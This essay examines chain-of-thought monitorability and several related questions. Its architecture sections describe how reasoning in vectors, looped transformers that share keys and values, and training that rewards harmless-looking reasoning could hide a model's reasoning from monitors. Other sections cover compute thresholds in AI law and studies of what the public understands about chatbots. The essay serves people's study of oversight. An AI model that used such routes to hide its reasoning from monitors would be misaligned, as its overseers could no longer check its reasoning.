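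A company can check all of this and reject a design before paying for a training run, because the check requires only the architecture, the training plan and the way the company intends to run the model. Testing the text itself requires a finished model, and researchers have not agreed on how to do it. A drawback of the rule is that it does not account for what ordinary post-training does to the text. If reinforcement learning turned the chain of thought into gibberish, the text would still count as readable and the measured depth would not change. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation deliberately and recommend measuring readability separately. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research asks companies to share evidence on both architecture and training.

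The two groups also count steps differently. Sheffield and colleagues let a single gate compute any function of two 32-bit values, so several small operations can merge into one. Gemma 3 1B has 22 layers that attend only to the last 512 tokens, with a depth of 73 each, and 4 that attend to the whole text, with a depth of 79. Choosing the output token adds 32:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the same network at 4,490. Depths are therefore comparable only under one set of rules, and a company with a secret design would do best to report its depth as a multiple of a public model's. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d entries and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give an approximation:

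Depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

The brackets mean rounding up. With 61 layers, 6,144 entries and 131,072 tokens, the result is 61 × (52 + 17 + 17), or about 5,200. By their count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token, so it would double every three to four years if present trends continue.

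### Feeding internal states back

Developers could remove the need for readable text by returning something other than a token to the first layer. The two designs look like this:

**Reasoning in text:** question → all layers → word → all layers → word → all layers → answer

**Reasoning in internal states:** question → all layers → vector → all layers → vector → all layers → answer

The longest stretch between readable points is one forward pass in the first design, but in the second it runs from the question to the answer. Nobody can read the vectors that led to the answer, even if the answer itself is in perfect English. COCONUT, an experimental method from Meta, uses the second design, feeding the last layer's vector into the first layer in place of a word's embedding. A network with a depth of 5,200 that took 1,000 such steps would have an opaque serial depth of 5.2 million, about 300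 times the highest figure for an open model that reasons in text.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare how depth grows with the number of layers and tokens in several designs. The last column applies their results to a network with 61 layers and 1,000 tokens or steps of reasoning, counting each layer as one step.

| Design | What carries over from one step to the next | Longest opaque path |
|---|---|---|
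| Standard transformer | Words | 61 |
| Recurrent network | Words and a running state | 61 + 1,000 = 1,061 |
| Chain of thought in vectors | A vector | 61 × 1,000 = 61,000 |
| Text diffusion, which revises a whole draft in rounds | A draft in words | 61 |
| Lasting memory that stores vectors | Vectors from earlier tasks | No limit |

Some current models fall between these rows. Sheffield and colleagues rate Mamba and DeltaNet, two designs for layers that keep a running state, as only moderately deeper than a standard transformer. The running state seems to put them in the second row, but a parallel calculation with far fewer successive steps gives the same result. Text diffusion has a low depth only if the draft is all that carries over from one round to the next. Google's DiffusionGemma also passes vectors between rounds, so it counts as deep. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that even a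 draft in words would be harder for people to follow than a chain of reasoning written from start to finish, because the draft changes everywhere at once.

A model can also write a chain of thought and pass vectors along beside it. The text would look the same, but the model's reasoning could also pass through the vectors. Raschka, who writes books on building language models, describes a recent experiment with this design, called the full-bandwidth transformer. A small base model wrote shorter reasoning on mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but its reasoning was no longer shorter after it was trained to follow instructions. On this evidence, developers don't yet gain much from the design.

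### Looped transformers

A looped transformer sends each token's vector through the same layers several times before producing the next token. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, runs its 22 layers twice, so a pass has the depth of 44 layers while the model stores the weights of only 22. Looping multiplies the depth of a pass by the number of loops, but each pass still ends by producing a token. For the argument about readable text, a looped model is therefore no worse than an ordinary model with the same depth per pass.

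Some designs would be much worse because they let loops share the keys and values that a model stores for earlier tokens. The first loop at a new token can then use what the last loop computed at an earlier token, so information passes from the last loop back to the first without being written as a word. Sheffield and colleagues calculate that the depth of such a model grows in proportion to the length of the text.

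The question became urgent in September 2026, when The Information, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses looping. Kahn treats the report as fact, while Raschka finds it very likely but unconfirmed. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and according to Raschka, Astra does. Kahn writes that a looped model produces no natural language except its final answer, but that describes a model that does all its reasoning in loops. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra still belongs to the first line of the diagram.

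His critics worry more about later models. In *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a forum post from the same month, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that a company could increase the number of loops with little or no further training. Researchers have trained a small model with a varying number of loops and then run it with up to 64. But more loops require more computation, and Nanbeige's developers stopped at two because a third brought only small gains.

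The commercial pressure may be weaker than it sounds. Kahn cites savings of 50 to 90 percent in computing power, but a study that Raschka describes estimated that looping saves 6.8 to 18 percent of training compute when looped and ordinary models have about the same computing per token, number of weights and memory use. Those smaller savings are still worthwhile for a company that spends billions on computing. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that technical and commercial pressures could end developers' ability to read a model's reasoning.

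According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody outside the company knows whether the architecture is the cause. Raschka points to shorter chains of thought, which more capable models tend to write anyway. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, but say the cause is unclear. Pachocki had said that monitoring was becoming harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

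### How much a low depth guarantees

A bound on depth describes what a network could compute. Trained networks may do much less, as the Qwen3 models did when they had to track rotations without a chain of thought, so a high bound doesn't prove that a model reasons silently. Some of the depth may even be irrelevant. More than 12,000 of the steps counted for DeepSeek-V4-Pro come from a normalisation procedure that handles 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their measure.

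Specialists in circuit complexity told Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, whom the forum post quotes, that a limit on depth rules out little unless it is very low. Irving considers hundreds of layers far too many for a limit to rule out much. The post also cites tests of how long a task models can complete without writing anything down. In those tests, 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubling of the task length. At that rate, twice as many layers would allow tasks about six times as long. The post's author warns that other differences between the models may have affected the result and that repeating the same layers probably helps less than adding new ones.

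Some harmful actions don't require long reasoning. For example, an agent with permission to delete a company's database can do it with one command. Korbak and colleagues expect this problem to grow as people routinely trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks and as models can do more in a single forward pass.

Readable text can also be incomplete. The architecture forces a long computation to pass some of its information through the text, but the rest can stay in the vectors. Earlier studies that Korbak and colleagues cite found chains of thought that did not fully represent how a model had reached its answer. Rewarding a model for harmless-looking chains of thought may make them a less accurate record, and greatly extending reinforcement learning on final answers may make them less like ordinary English. An openly malicious chain of thought is therefore good evidence of a problem, but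 a harmless-looking one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

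## How much of this people who work on AI policy need to know

In *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky describes a conference in Washington for people who work on AI policy, where two people asked him whether he could explain how transformers work. He began a beginner's explanation of queries, keys and values, and talked for some time before they managed to interrupt. They were AI programmers who had been asking the same question of everyone there who claimed to work in AI policy, and they said nobody else had been able to answer it so far. Yudkowsky writes that this worried him a bit, but he doesn't say how many people they had asked.

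Even so, he and Soares think policy people probably don't need to be able to sketch the query, key and value matrices. They would like at least one person in a group of dozens to be able to, because a detail can contain an important fact. They care more that everyone knows some broader facts about how developers make and use these models.

### Grown models, and the split between training and running

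Training sets a model's weights, and nobody decides its behaviour line by line. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot Grok 3 began to call itself MechaHitler. Yudkowsky and Soares think it matters whether its builders wanted this or caused it by accident while pushing the model in some other direction. To find the cause, an investigator could read Grok's standing instructions as they would read the code of ordinary software. They could not read its weights that way, so they would also have to ask how the company trained the model and what it tested before release.

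Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty to halt the race to build AI that is smarter than people. Whoever drafts one needs to know that developers first train a model and then run it, with the weights fixed, each time someone uses it. A treaty could therefore ban large training runs and leave existing models in service. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains that training works best with all the chips in one data centre, while a company can run a trained model across many sites. Inspectors who watch only the largest data centres could miss much of this later use.

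Yudkowsky and Soares warn that this split between training a model and running it is a temporary feature of current algorithms, and that a treaty based on it would have to change if the algorithms did. The two already overlap in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on answers it has written. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) adds the case of agents that keep learning while they work, which would have no separate training stage to regulate.

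They also write that today's models have about 1 percent as many weights as a human brain has synapses, and that knowing this may make it easier to see that AI won't stay at its present level. This suggestion is weaker, because a weight is not a synapse and the ratio doesn't show how ability grows with size.

### A component that nobody could explain

Yudkowsky admits that he can't describe from memory how a SwiGLU differs from a GLU. He once looked it up, found that the difference didn't matter to anything larger, and didn't memorise it. But he thinks people should know how the SwiGLU came about.

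Both are versions of the feed-forward network in each transformer layer. Where the original version starts with a single matrix, a gated version starts with two and multiplies their results entry by entry, so that one result controls how much of the other gets through:

FFN(x) = (Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂

Here ⊗ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish is a smooth version of the rule that sets negative numbers to zero. A plain GLU uses a function that maps every number into the range from 0 to 1 instead of Swish.

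In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) compared eight versions of this network. He made the middle of the gated versions a third narrower so that all the models had the same number of weights. After the full training run, the loss on unseen text was 1.677 with the original version and 1.636 with SwiGLU, which corresponds to raising the typical probability of the correct token from 18.7 to 19.5 percent. In shorter runs, which he repeated, the gap was more than five times the usual variation between runs, so it is unlikely to be due to luck.

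Shazeer offered no other explanation either. He wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". The wording is a joke, but he was serious about having no explanation. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for that success as poorly understood, and looks for them in how gates affect the course of training.

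Being unable to explain why a component lowers the loss doesn't make a model dangerous, but it weakens an expert's claim that years of building models have taught him, in a way outsiders can't follow, that they are safe. Yudkowsky and Soares advise asking such an expert for the formula or the experiment. They write that experts in other sciences can usually point to one, and that they can't recall a case in which knowledge supposedly closed to technically literate outsiders turned out to be true.

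### The case for more technical depth

Samar Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, expects more of policy specialists. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) criticises "policy scholars who treat the technical substrate as a black box" and whose proposals accumulate "without engagement with the actual mechanisms that could implement them". He also criticises computer scientists, who he thinks treat governance as something to solve in code.

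Ansari's own survey shows technical limits that such scholars can miss. He lists twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models after training, and finds that the technology for fifteen of them is already in commercial use. But he rates none of the twenty as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Anyone who can fine-tune a model can also remove the restrictions that training put into its weights, so a law that relied on those restrictions would do little about models whose weights are public. The ratings are mostly one person's judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

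Ansari is concerned with what rules can achieve, while others think that people in politics misjudge the danger itself. On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Nathalie Maréchal describes a politician with a long record on labour rights who "became convinced that the doomers were right", against what she calls an overwhelming scientific consensus. Her example gives little reason to think that policymakers need technical depth, because she asked around Washington and found nobody who knew why he had changed his mind, so she can't trace the change to a technical misunderstanding. There is also no such consensus, since researchers who know the architecture well disagree about the danger.

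### What a longer text costs

Yudkowsky and Soares do give one example in which how attention works might matter to policy. They write that an AI that handles a project ten times as large needs a hundred times the computation unless its designers do something clever. We can check this by counting operations.

Take a layer of a textbook transformer in which each token's vector has d entries and the text has n tokens. The matrices for queries, keys, values and the output have d² weights each. The two feed-forward matrices have 4d² each, because the middle of that network is usually four times as wide as the vector. That makes 12d² weights, and each takes one multiplication and one addition per token, or 24d² operations. Comparing one query with n keys takes about 2nd operations, and adding up n weighted values takes another 2nd. The cost per token and layer is therefore about

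24d² + 4nd

Only the second term depends on the length of the text, and it equals the first when n = 6d. In a network as wide as the largest K2-Horizon model, with d = 6,144, that happens at about 37,000 tokens, or roughly a hundred pages. We multiply by n to get the computation for the whole text.

| Text grows from | In tokens, for d = 6,144 | Cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06d to 0.6d | 370 to 3,700 | 11 times |
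| 0.6d to 6d | 3,700 to 37,000 | 18 times |
| 6d to 60d | 37,000 to 370,000 | 55 times |
| 60d to 600d | 370,000 to 3.7 million | 92 times |

The increase in computation approaches a hundredfold only for extremely long texts. The formula also assumes that every token draws on the whole text, although the mask hides later tokens. Software that skips the hidden pairs does about half the attention computation, which lowers the factor of 55 to 40.

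Designers have also found several of the clever workarounds that Yudkowsky and Soares had in mind. Ignoring the computation needed for compression, the DeepSeek-V4 layers that store 4 tokens in one entry divide the second term by four, so a network of the same width would reach the crossover at 147,000 tokens instead of 37,000. With 128 tokens per entry, it would reach it at 4.7 million. Layers that keep a running state of fixed size use the same amount of computation per token however long the text is. An agent can also avoid the problem by searching a large codebase and opening only the files it needs. The computation that attention requires is therefore a poor reason to expect AI to stay confined to small projects, though it is a reason to expect higher bills for long documents.

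### Thresholds on training compute

Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have based rules on another technical fact, the amount of computing used in training. They measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, officials presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The company can contest this by showing that the model is less capable than the figure suggests (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

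California set its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* specifies that the total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. New York and Illinois use the same figure in laws that take effect in January 2027. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine describes these laws in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue of about $500 million or more.

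These rules are based on the assumption that capability comes mainly from the computing a company does before release. There were good reasons to assume this. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that pre-training loss falls predictably as training compute rises, and that compute is easy to measure and hard to hide because few companies make the chips. A regulator can also apply a compute threshold before anyone has tested the model.

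Applying the European threshold for training compute takes some knowledge of the architecture. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at 6 FLOP per weight and token, 2 for the forward pass and about 4 for backpropagation. The largest K2-Horizon model has about 375 billion weights, but it is a mixture of experts and uses only about 23 billion of them on each token. It was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 23 billion × 15.1 trillion, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a fifth of the threshold. An official who did not know what a mixture of experts is would count all 375 billion weights, get 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and wrongly place the model at more than three times the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discuss how complex architectures make such estimates difficult, and present this method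 alongside one that starts from the hardware used.

Policy specialists have also made simpler mistakes about the thresholds. *What is California's AI safety law?*, an article from the think tank Brookings, says that no current model meets the Californian threshold and that the threshold is several orders of magnitude above current training runs. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 had already passed it in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law, and that Grok 4 is at about five times the threshold. The mistake matters because it would lead readers to think the law applies only to future models. Looking up a published estimate would have prevented it, and no knowledge of queries and keys would have helped.

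For some models, estimates of training compute are too imprecise to show whether the law applies. Epoch AI thinks that training Claude Opus 4 probably took between 5 × 10²⁵ and 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a range that includes the American threshold, and labels its figure speculative. In such cases, outsiders depend on the company to report whether the model is covered.

The number of models above a fixed threshold also grows quickly. Epoch AI projected around 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The EU's threshold is lower. France and Germany have pushed to raise it to spare local companies, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, but as of April 2026 it had not committed to doing so, according to Bertuzzi's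 *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

### Capability added after training

Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models it covers, but it would worsen a second problem. A model that reasons at length before answering gets some of its ability from computing at run time, which none of these thresholds counts. Ord suggests a rule of thumb for comparing the two:

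effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of run-time compute

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. The figure of 0.7 lies between estimates of 0.5 and 1 from earlier research. The table applies the rule to a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold. It shows how much more run-time compute the model would need to perform like a larger one.

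| Value of ten times the run-time compute | To match 10²⁵ FLOP | To match 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 orders of magnitude | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 0.7 | 27 times | 720 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |

A factor of 27 is ordinary for a reasoning model. Writing 2,600 tokens of reasoning before a 100-token answer is enough to reach about that factor. Ord thought that OpenAI's deep research tool, while itself below 10²⁶ FLOP, might already outperform a system pre-trained with that much compute.

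His rule is rough, and he names its main limits. Many methods reach a plateau beyond which more run-time compute adds nothing, though laboratories were raising these plateaus quickly. Extra compute also helps most in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and on tasks that take people a long time. A small model given a huge amount of run-time compute might therefore match a large one at finding a flaw in software but do worse at most other tasks.

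An obvious fix is to count both training and run-time compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* proposes a weighted sum of their logarithms, which has the same form as Ord's rule. Ord objects that the present thresholds identify dangerous models, whereas a combined threshold would depend on how someone uses the model. The same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* also raises the practical difficulty that several parties can share a long computation without knowing one another, or store the results for a different agent to use later.

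Ansari would keep the thresholds as a first filter and add rules for the companies that run models. Some researchers have proposed that cloud providers identify customers who rent large amounts of computing for training, much as banks identify customers to prevent money laundering. Ansari thinks the idea also applies to running models, but the provider would have to monitor many small automated requests instead of a few large customers, and monitoring individual requests intrudes much more on people's privacy.

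He is right that the EU's threshold does not cover run-time compute, but Article 51 also lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission acknowledged in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that such models may pose systemic risks through their reach or through scaffolding, the software that turns a model into an agent. Using this power requires someone who can judge from tests what a model can do, and the compute threshold was supposed to make that work unnecessary.

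### Which facts change a decision

A simple way to sort technical facts is to ask whether a policy maker would decide differently if the fact were otherwise.

| Fact | Decision that depends on it |
|---|---|
| Training produces the behaviour, and nobody writes it out | Whether to require tests before release or accept a company's description of its design |
| Training and running are separate stages | Whether a treaty can ban large training runs and leave existing models in use |
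| A mixture of experts uses few of its weights on each token | Whether a model is above a compute threshold |
| Run-time reasoning can replace some training | Whether a model below the threshold can go untested |
| Some designs reason in vectors instead of words, which raises their opaque serial depth | Whether to accept reading the chain of thought as a safeguard |
| Attention costs more per token in longer texts | None of the rules above, though it affects forecasts of price |
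| SwiGLU uses a different curve from GLU | None known |

It is harder to say whether people who work on AI policy need to know the formula for attention. An official can set a threshold or order a test without it. But a looped transformer becomes much harder to monitor if its loops share the stored keys and values of earlier tokens. When reports in September 2026 described GPT-6 Astra as looped, an official needed to have heard of keys and values, or to have a colleague who had, to ask OpenAI whether the model's loops share them.

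## What the public thinks a chatbot does, and what teaching the mechanism changes

Officials who write rules for AI answer to voters, and most voters can't say even roughly how a chatbot produces a reply. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults what an AI system is doing when it responds to a question. In *How do people think AI works?*, Mishra (2026) analysed the data the institute published.

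| What people think the system does | Share |
|---|---|
| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Relays an answer that a person writes in the background | 6% |

The 28 percent who answered correctly is within the survey's margin of error of the 25 percent expected from random guessing. Nearly half chose the database, though, so people were not picking at random. Using chatbots apparently doesn't correct this idea. Among regular users, 27 percent gave the right answer and 44 percent chose the database.

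Mishra counts everyone outside the 28 percent as wrong, which is a little harsh on those who chose the database. Many chatbots can search the web, so someone who has watched one list its sources has some reason to say it looks things up. Without a search, however, the model has no stored list of answers to draw from.

People did somewhat better on how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine percent said the systems read huge amounts of text, 33 percent thought programmers wrote rules, and 23 percent thought people typed in answers to millions of questions. The belief in written rules matters for policy because someone who holds it will assume that a chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler was programmed to do so.

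Mishra suspects that people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database trust it too much, because they take the answers for verified facts. He gives no figures on their trust, but he reports that only 51 percent of the public knew that an AI "hallucinating" means it is making things up. Another 21 percent thought the word meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18 percent thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the system.

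People may know that AI can be wrong without knowing the term "hallucinating". Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Only 40 percent said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is hallucinating, but 74 percent agreed that even a definitive answer from an AI might be wrong. More than half had seen an AI give a wrong answer that sounded real. Such experiences can teach someone to check a chatbot's answers without teaching them why the model makes mistakes.

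### Worry about AI, with and without the mechanism

Americans are using AI more, and many dislike where it is going. Pew Research Center (2026) reported in June that about half of US adults now use chatbots, and roughly one in four do so daily. According to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), 40 percent of the 5,119 people in Pew's survey think AI will make society worse, and nearly two thirds say it is advancing too quickly. Two thirds also don't trust the government to regulate it. Even so, a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 65 percent of Americans favour government regulation of AI.

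The Searchlight survey also covered attitudes to AI, and the institute's analysis concentrated on them. Mishra compares people's knowledge by age, education and chatbot use, but not by their opinions on risk or regulation. We can't tell from the overall percentages how knowledge and opinion are connected. If 65 percent of Searchlight's sample wanted regulation, each row of this table would fit both that figure and the 28 percent who gave the right answer.

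| Possible connection | Support among the 28% who were right | Support among the 72% who were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the mechanism removes all support | 0% | 90% |
| Knowing it makes no difference | 65% | 65% |
| Everyone who knows it supports regulation | 100% | 51% |

In every case, at least 37 of every 100 people both want regulation and gave a wrong answer about what a chatbot does. More than half of the supporters therefore reached their opinion without knowing the mechanism. But the people who do know it could be much more or much less likely than others to support regulation. The same people answered both parts of the Searchlight survey, so anyone with the data can work out which row is closest to the actual result.

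Comparing groups across surveys gives only a hint about whether knowing how AI works affects worry. Mishra found that college graduates knew more than others about how AI systems learn. If that knowledge affected worry, graduates' level of worry should differ from other people's. Eom and colleagues asked people to rate how risky AI will be for society on a five-point scale, and the share who chose one of the top two ratings was almost the same at every level of education: 48.3 percent of people with a high school education or less, 49.2 percent of those with some college, and 48.1 percent of graduates.

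Comparing age groups gives a different result. The youngest adults did best on Searchlight's question about learning, but they were also the most worried in Eom's survey, where 57 percent of people aged 18 to 25 chose one of the top two levels of risk, compared with 44 percent of those aged 65 and over. Eom's question covered every kind of risk, from lost jobs to catastrophe, and young adults have their whole careers ahead of them, so their worry may have nothing to do with knowing how a model is trained.

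Another of Eom's questions relates more directly to the fear of losing control. Forty-two percent of respondents agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33 percent disagreed. A person who agrees has little reason to worry about an AI system acting on its own, though they may still worry about the people who instruct it.

### People who know more about AI

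Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found that people who knew less about AI were typically keener on it. This pattern appeared in data from several countries and in six further studies. In four surveys, however, people expected those who know most about the technology to be the most willing to use it.

Tully and her co-authors found that people's views of AI's capability, ethics and impact on humanity didn't explain why those who knew less about AI were keener on it. People who knew less were more likely to see AI as magical and to feel awe when it did something that seems to require human qualities, such as writing a poem. The link between knowledge and keenness was different for tasks that don't seem to require such qualities. This suggests that knowledgeable people were less keen because AI impressed them less,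 not because they feared it more.

Longoni and her co-authors conclude that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, and that companies might benefit from presenting it as somewhat magical. The American Marketing Association, which published the study, adds in its summary, *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), that such marketing may lead customers to overestimate what the products can do.

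Pew's comparison of AI experts with the public points the other way. The Next Web reports that 56 percent of the experts expected AI to have a positive impact, compared with 17 percent of the public, and the experts presumably know far more about how models work. But someone can expect AI to do good on the whole and still think it might cause a disaster, so this question doesn't measure how much danger the experts see.

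Among students, the result depended on how researchers asked about risk. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education*, surveyed 139 students, most of them in computer science or data science at one American university. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as biased decisions and autonomous weapons, and judged ten descriptions of AI uses that named no risk, such as a platform that ranks job applicants. Students in AI-related fields were more concerned than the others about the named risks but noticed less risk in the descriptions. They were also more willing to adopt the systems described, unlike the knowledgeable consumers in Tully's studies.

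Only 23 of the 139 students came from other fields, so the comparison is rough. Yu and her co-authors also did not list extinction or loss of control among the named risks.

Even if all these studies agreed, they could not show how learning the mechanism affects someone's opinion. People who expect AI to do harm are less likely to work in the field, so the experts' optimism may have come before their knowledge. Experts also earn their living from AI, which may also make them optimistic. Members of the public may read about how chatbots work because they are already worried. To find out what the knowledge itself changes, researchers have to choose at random who receives it.

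### A five-minute lesson on attention

In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) used short videos to present language models in different ways. In November 2024 the team, mostly from Princeton and Stanford, recruited 470 US adults who had no background in computer science and said they knew little about AI. One group watched no video, and the others watched one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The team based these three presentations on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings, its purpose, and its supposed beliefs and intentions.

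The "machine" video explained how a model generates text word by word. It introduced attention with the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the...". A reader might use "favorite", "summer" and "to the" as clues that a pleasant place comes next. The narrator said attention works similarly, with many operations that each focus on a different clue. The model might then pick "beach" or "waterpark".

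The "tool" video covered uses of language models and tips for writing requests. The "companion" video compared talking to a model to talking to a close friend who cares. All three videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator and similar graphics, introductions and conclusions. Each also included a passage on how models learn from large amounts of text.

Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, including remembering, having intentions and feeling tired, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (highly). They also answered questions about their own attitudes. These were the main differences:

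| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 mental capacities | Companion video: 2.76 | All other groups: 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | Companion video: 5.00 | All other groups: 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | Companion video: 2.15 | All other groups: 1.62 |
| Likeness to humans | Companion video: 2.62 | All other groups: 2.15 |
| Trust in the output | Tool video: 4.77 | Companion video: 4.31 |
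| Confidence in getting a model to do what they want | Tool video: 5.39; machine video: 5.15 | No video: 4.70 |
| Overall feelings about language models | Machine video: 4.98 | No video: 4.48 |

Telling people that a model is a friend made them credit it with more of a mind, but a video explaining next-word prediction did not lower ratings of its mental capacities. Ratings of emotional capacities may have failed to fall because they were already close to the bottom of the scale, but ratings of cognitive capacities had plenty of room to fall and did not. It seems that people can hear that a model "simply" predicts words and still think it knows and remembers things.

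People who watched the machine video felt more positive about language models than people who watched nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Longoni's suggestion that demystifying AI makes it less appealing, although liking a technology is different from wanting to use it. The explanation of attention may not have caused the difference, because every video opened with the claim that language models have begun to have a huge impact, and the group without a video didn't hear it. The gain in confidence can't be due to learning the mechanism alone, since the tool video produced it too.

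Watching any video also made people more certain of their ratings of the models' mental capacities, although the ratings themselves were about the same. Average certainty was 4.95 with a video and 4.47 without one.

The participants were not typical of the public, since about 94 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. The machine video also taught that a chatbot predicts words, which is the premise of the argument that it can't understand anything, but left out post-training, which makes a chatbot more than an imitator of the text it was trained on. A lesson that included post-training might have had a different effect.

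### Answers that contradict themselves

In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of behaviour. Each person answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether divers can visit the sunken city of Port Royal. Beside each question they saw a response from "Theta", a fictitious chatbot whose responses GPT-4o had written in advance. Half of Theta's answers were wrong and, independently, half of its responses contradicted themselves. One said that people can dive at Port Royal and then that the authorities have completely banned diving there.

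The team measured reliance by how often people gave the same answer as Theta. The videos made no clear difference overall:

| Group | Agreement with Theta |
|---|---|
| No video | 75.8% |
| Machine video | 75.1% |
| Tool video | 74.4% |
| Companion video | 76.6% |

A difference appeared when the team separated the responses that contradicted themselves from the others. Across all groups, people agreed with 85 percent of the consistent responses and 62 percent of the contradictory ones. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with 87 percent and 57 percent, so contradictions lowered their agreement more. Chen and colleagues suggest that thinking of a model as a machine may help people stay vigilant.

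This vigilance doesn't necessarily lead to more right answers. Theta's final answer was correct in half of the contradictory responses, so if viewers of the machine video simply rejected more of these responses, they rejected as many right answers as wrong ones.

We can also infer little from the result about the invented facts that chatbots are known for, because a false birthday or dissertation title usually contradicts nothing in the rest of the answer. Viewers of the machine video accepted 87 percent of the consistent responses, half of which were false. The team had chosen questions that few people could answer from memory, and it did not test whether any video helped people reject false but consistent responses. The experiment only weakly supports Mishra's hope that people will trust chatbots less once they know that the models generate text instead of retrieving it.

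Using a flawed chatbot did seem to change some people's beliefs. Half of the participants rated the models' mental capacities before answering the questions with Theta, and the other half did so afterwards. Among those who had watched the tool video, the rating for cognitive capacities was 5.33 before using Theta and 4.79 after. For the companion video, it was 5.83 before and 5.41 after. Seeing a model contradict itself may therefore change beliefs more than hearing how it works. The evidence is thin, since the analysis was exploratory and showed no clear effect with all the groups combined.

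Nine months after the original experiment, the companion video again made people attribute more of a mind to language models. On the items used in both studies, the average rating for cognitive capacities fell from 5.58 to 5.22. Chen and colleagues think this may be because people had become more familiar with the technology. But they selected the original participants by how much they knew about AI and the new ones by how often they used language models, which could also explain the fall.

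### Ten answers instead of one

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust, Reliability*, tried to convey one part of the mechanism, sampling, by showing its effects. Because of sampling, a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, but users who see a single answer may not realise this. The Harvard researchers had 19 people, nearly all graduate students, read either one answer from GPT-4 or ten answers to the same question side by side. Another version highlighted similar passages across the ten answers in the same colour.

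Every participant saw all three versions and rated the model's trustworthiness and human likeness after each one. The ratings did not differ significantly between versions. With only 19 people, the study could have missed a small or medium effect. Many participants were also studying computer science, and they already had little tendency to attribute human qualities to machines, so the ten answers had little to correct.

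In interviews, participants drew opposite conclusions from seeing the model give different answers to the same question. One said that a single answer would have been persuasive, but that the different answers showed the model "has no idea what it's talking about". Another took the variety as a sign that the model knew a great deal. A third said the variation made the model seem more human, because a person asked the same question ten times would also vary the wording.

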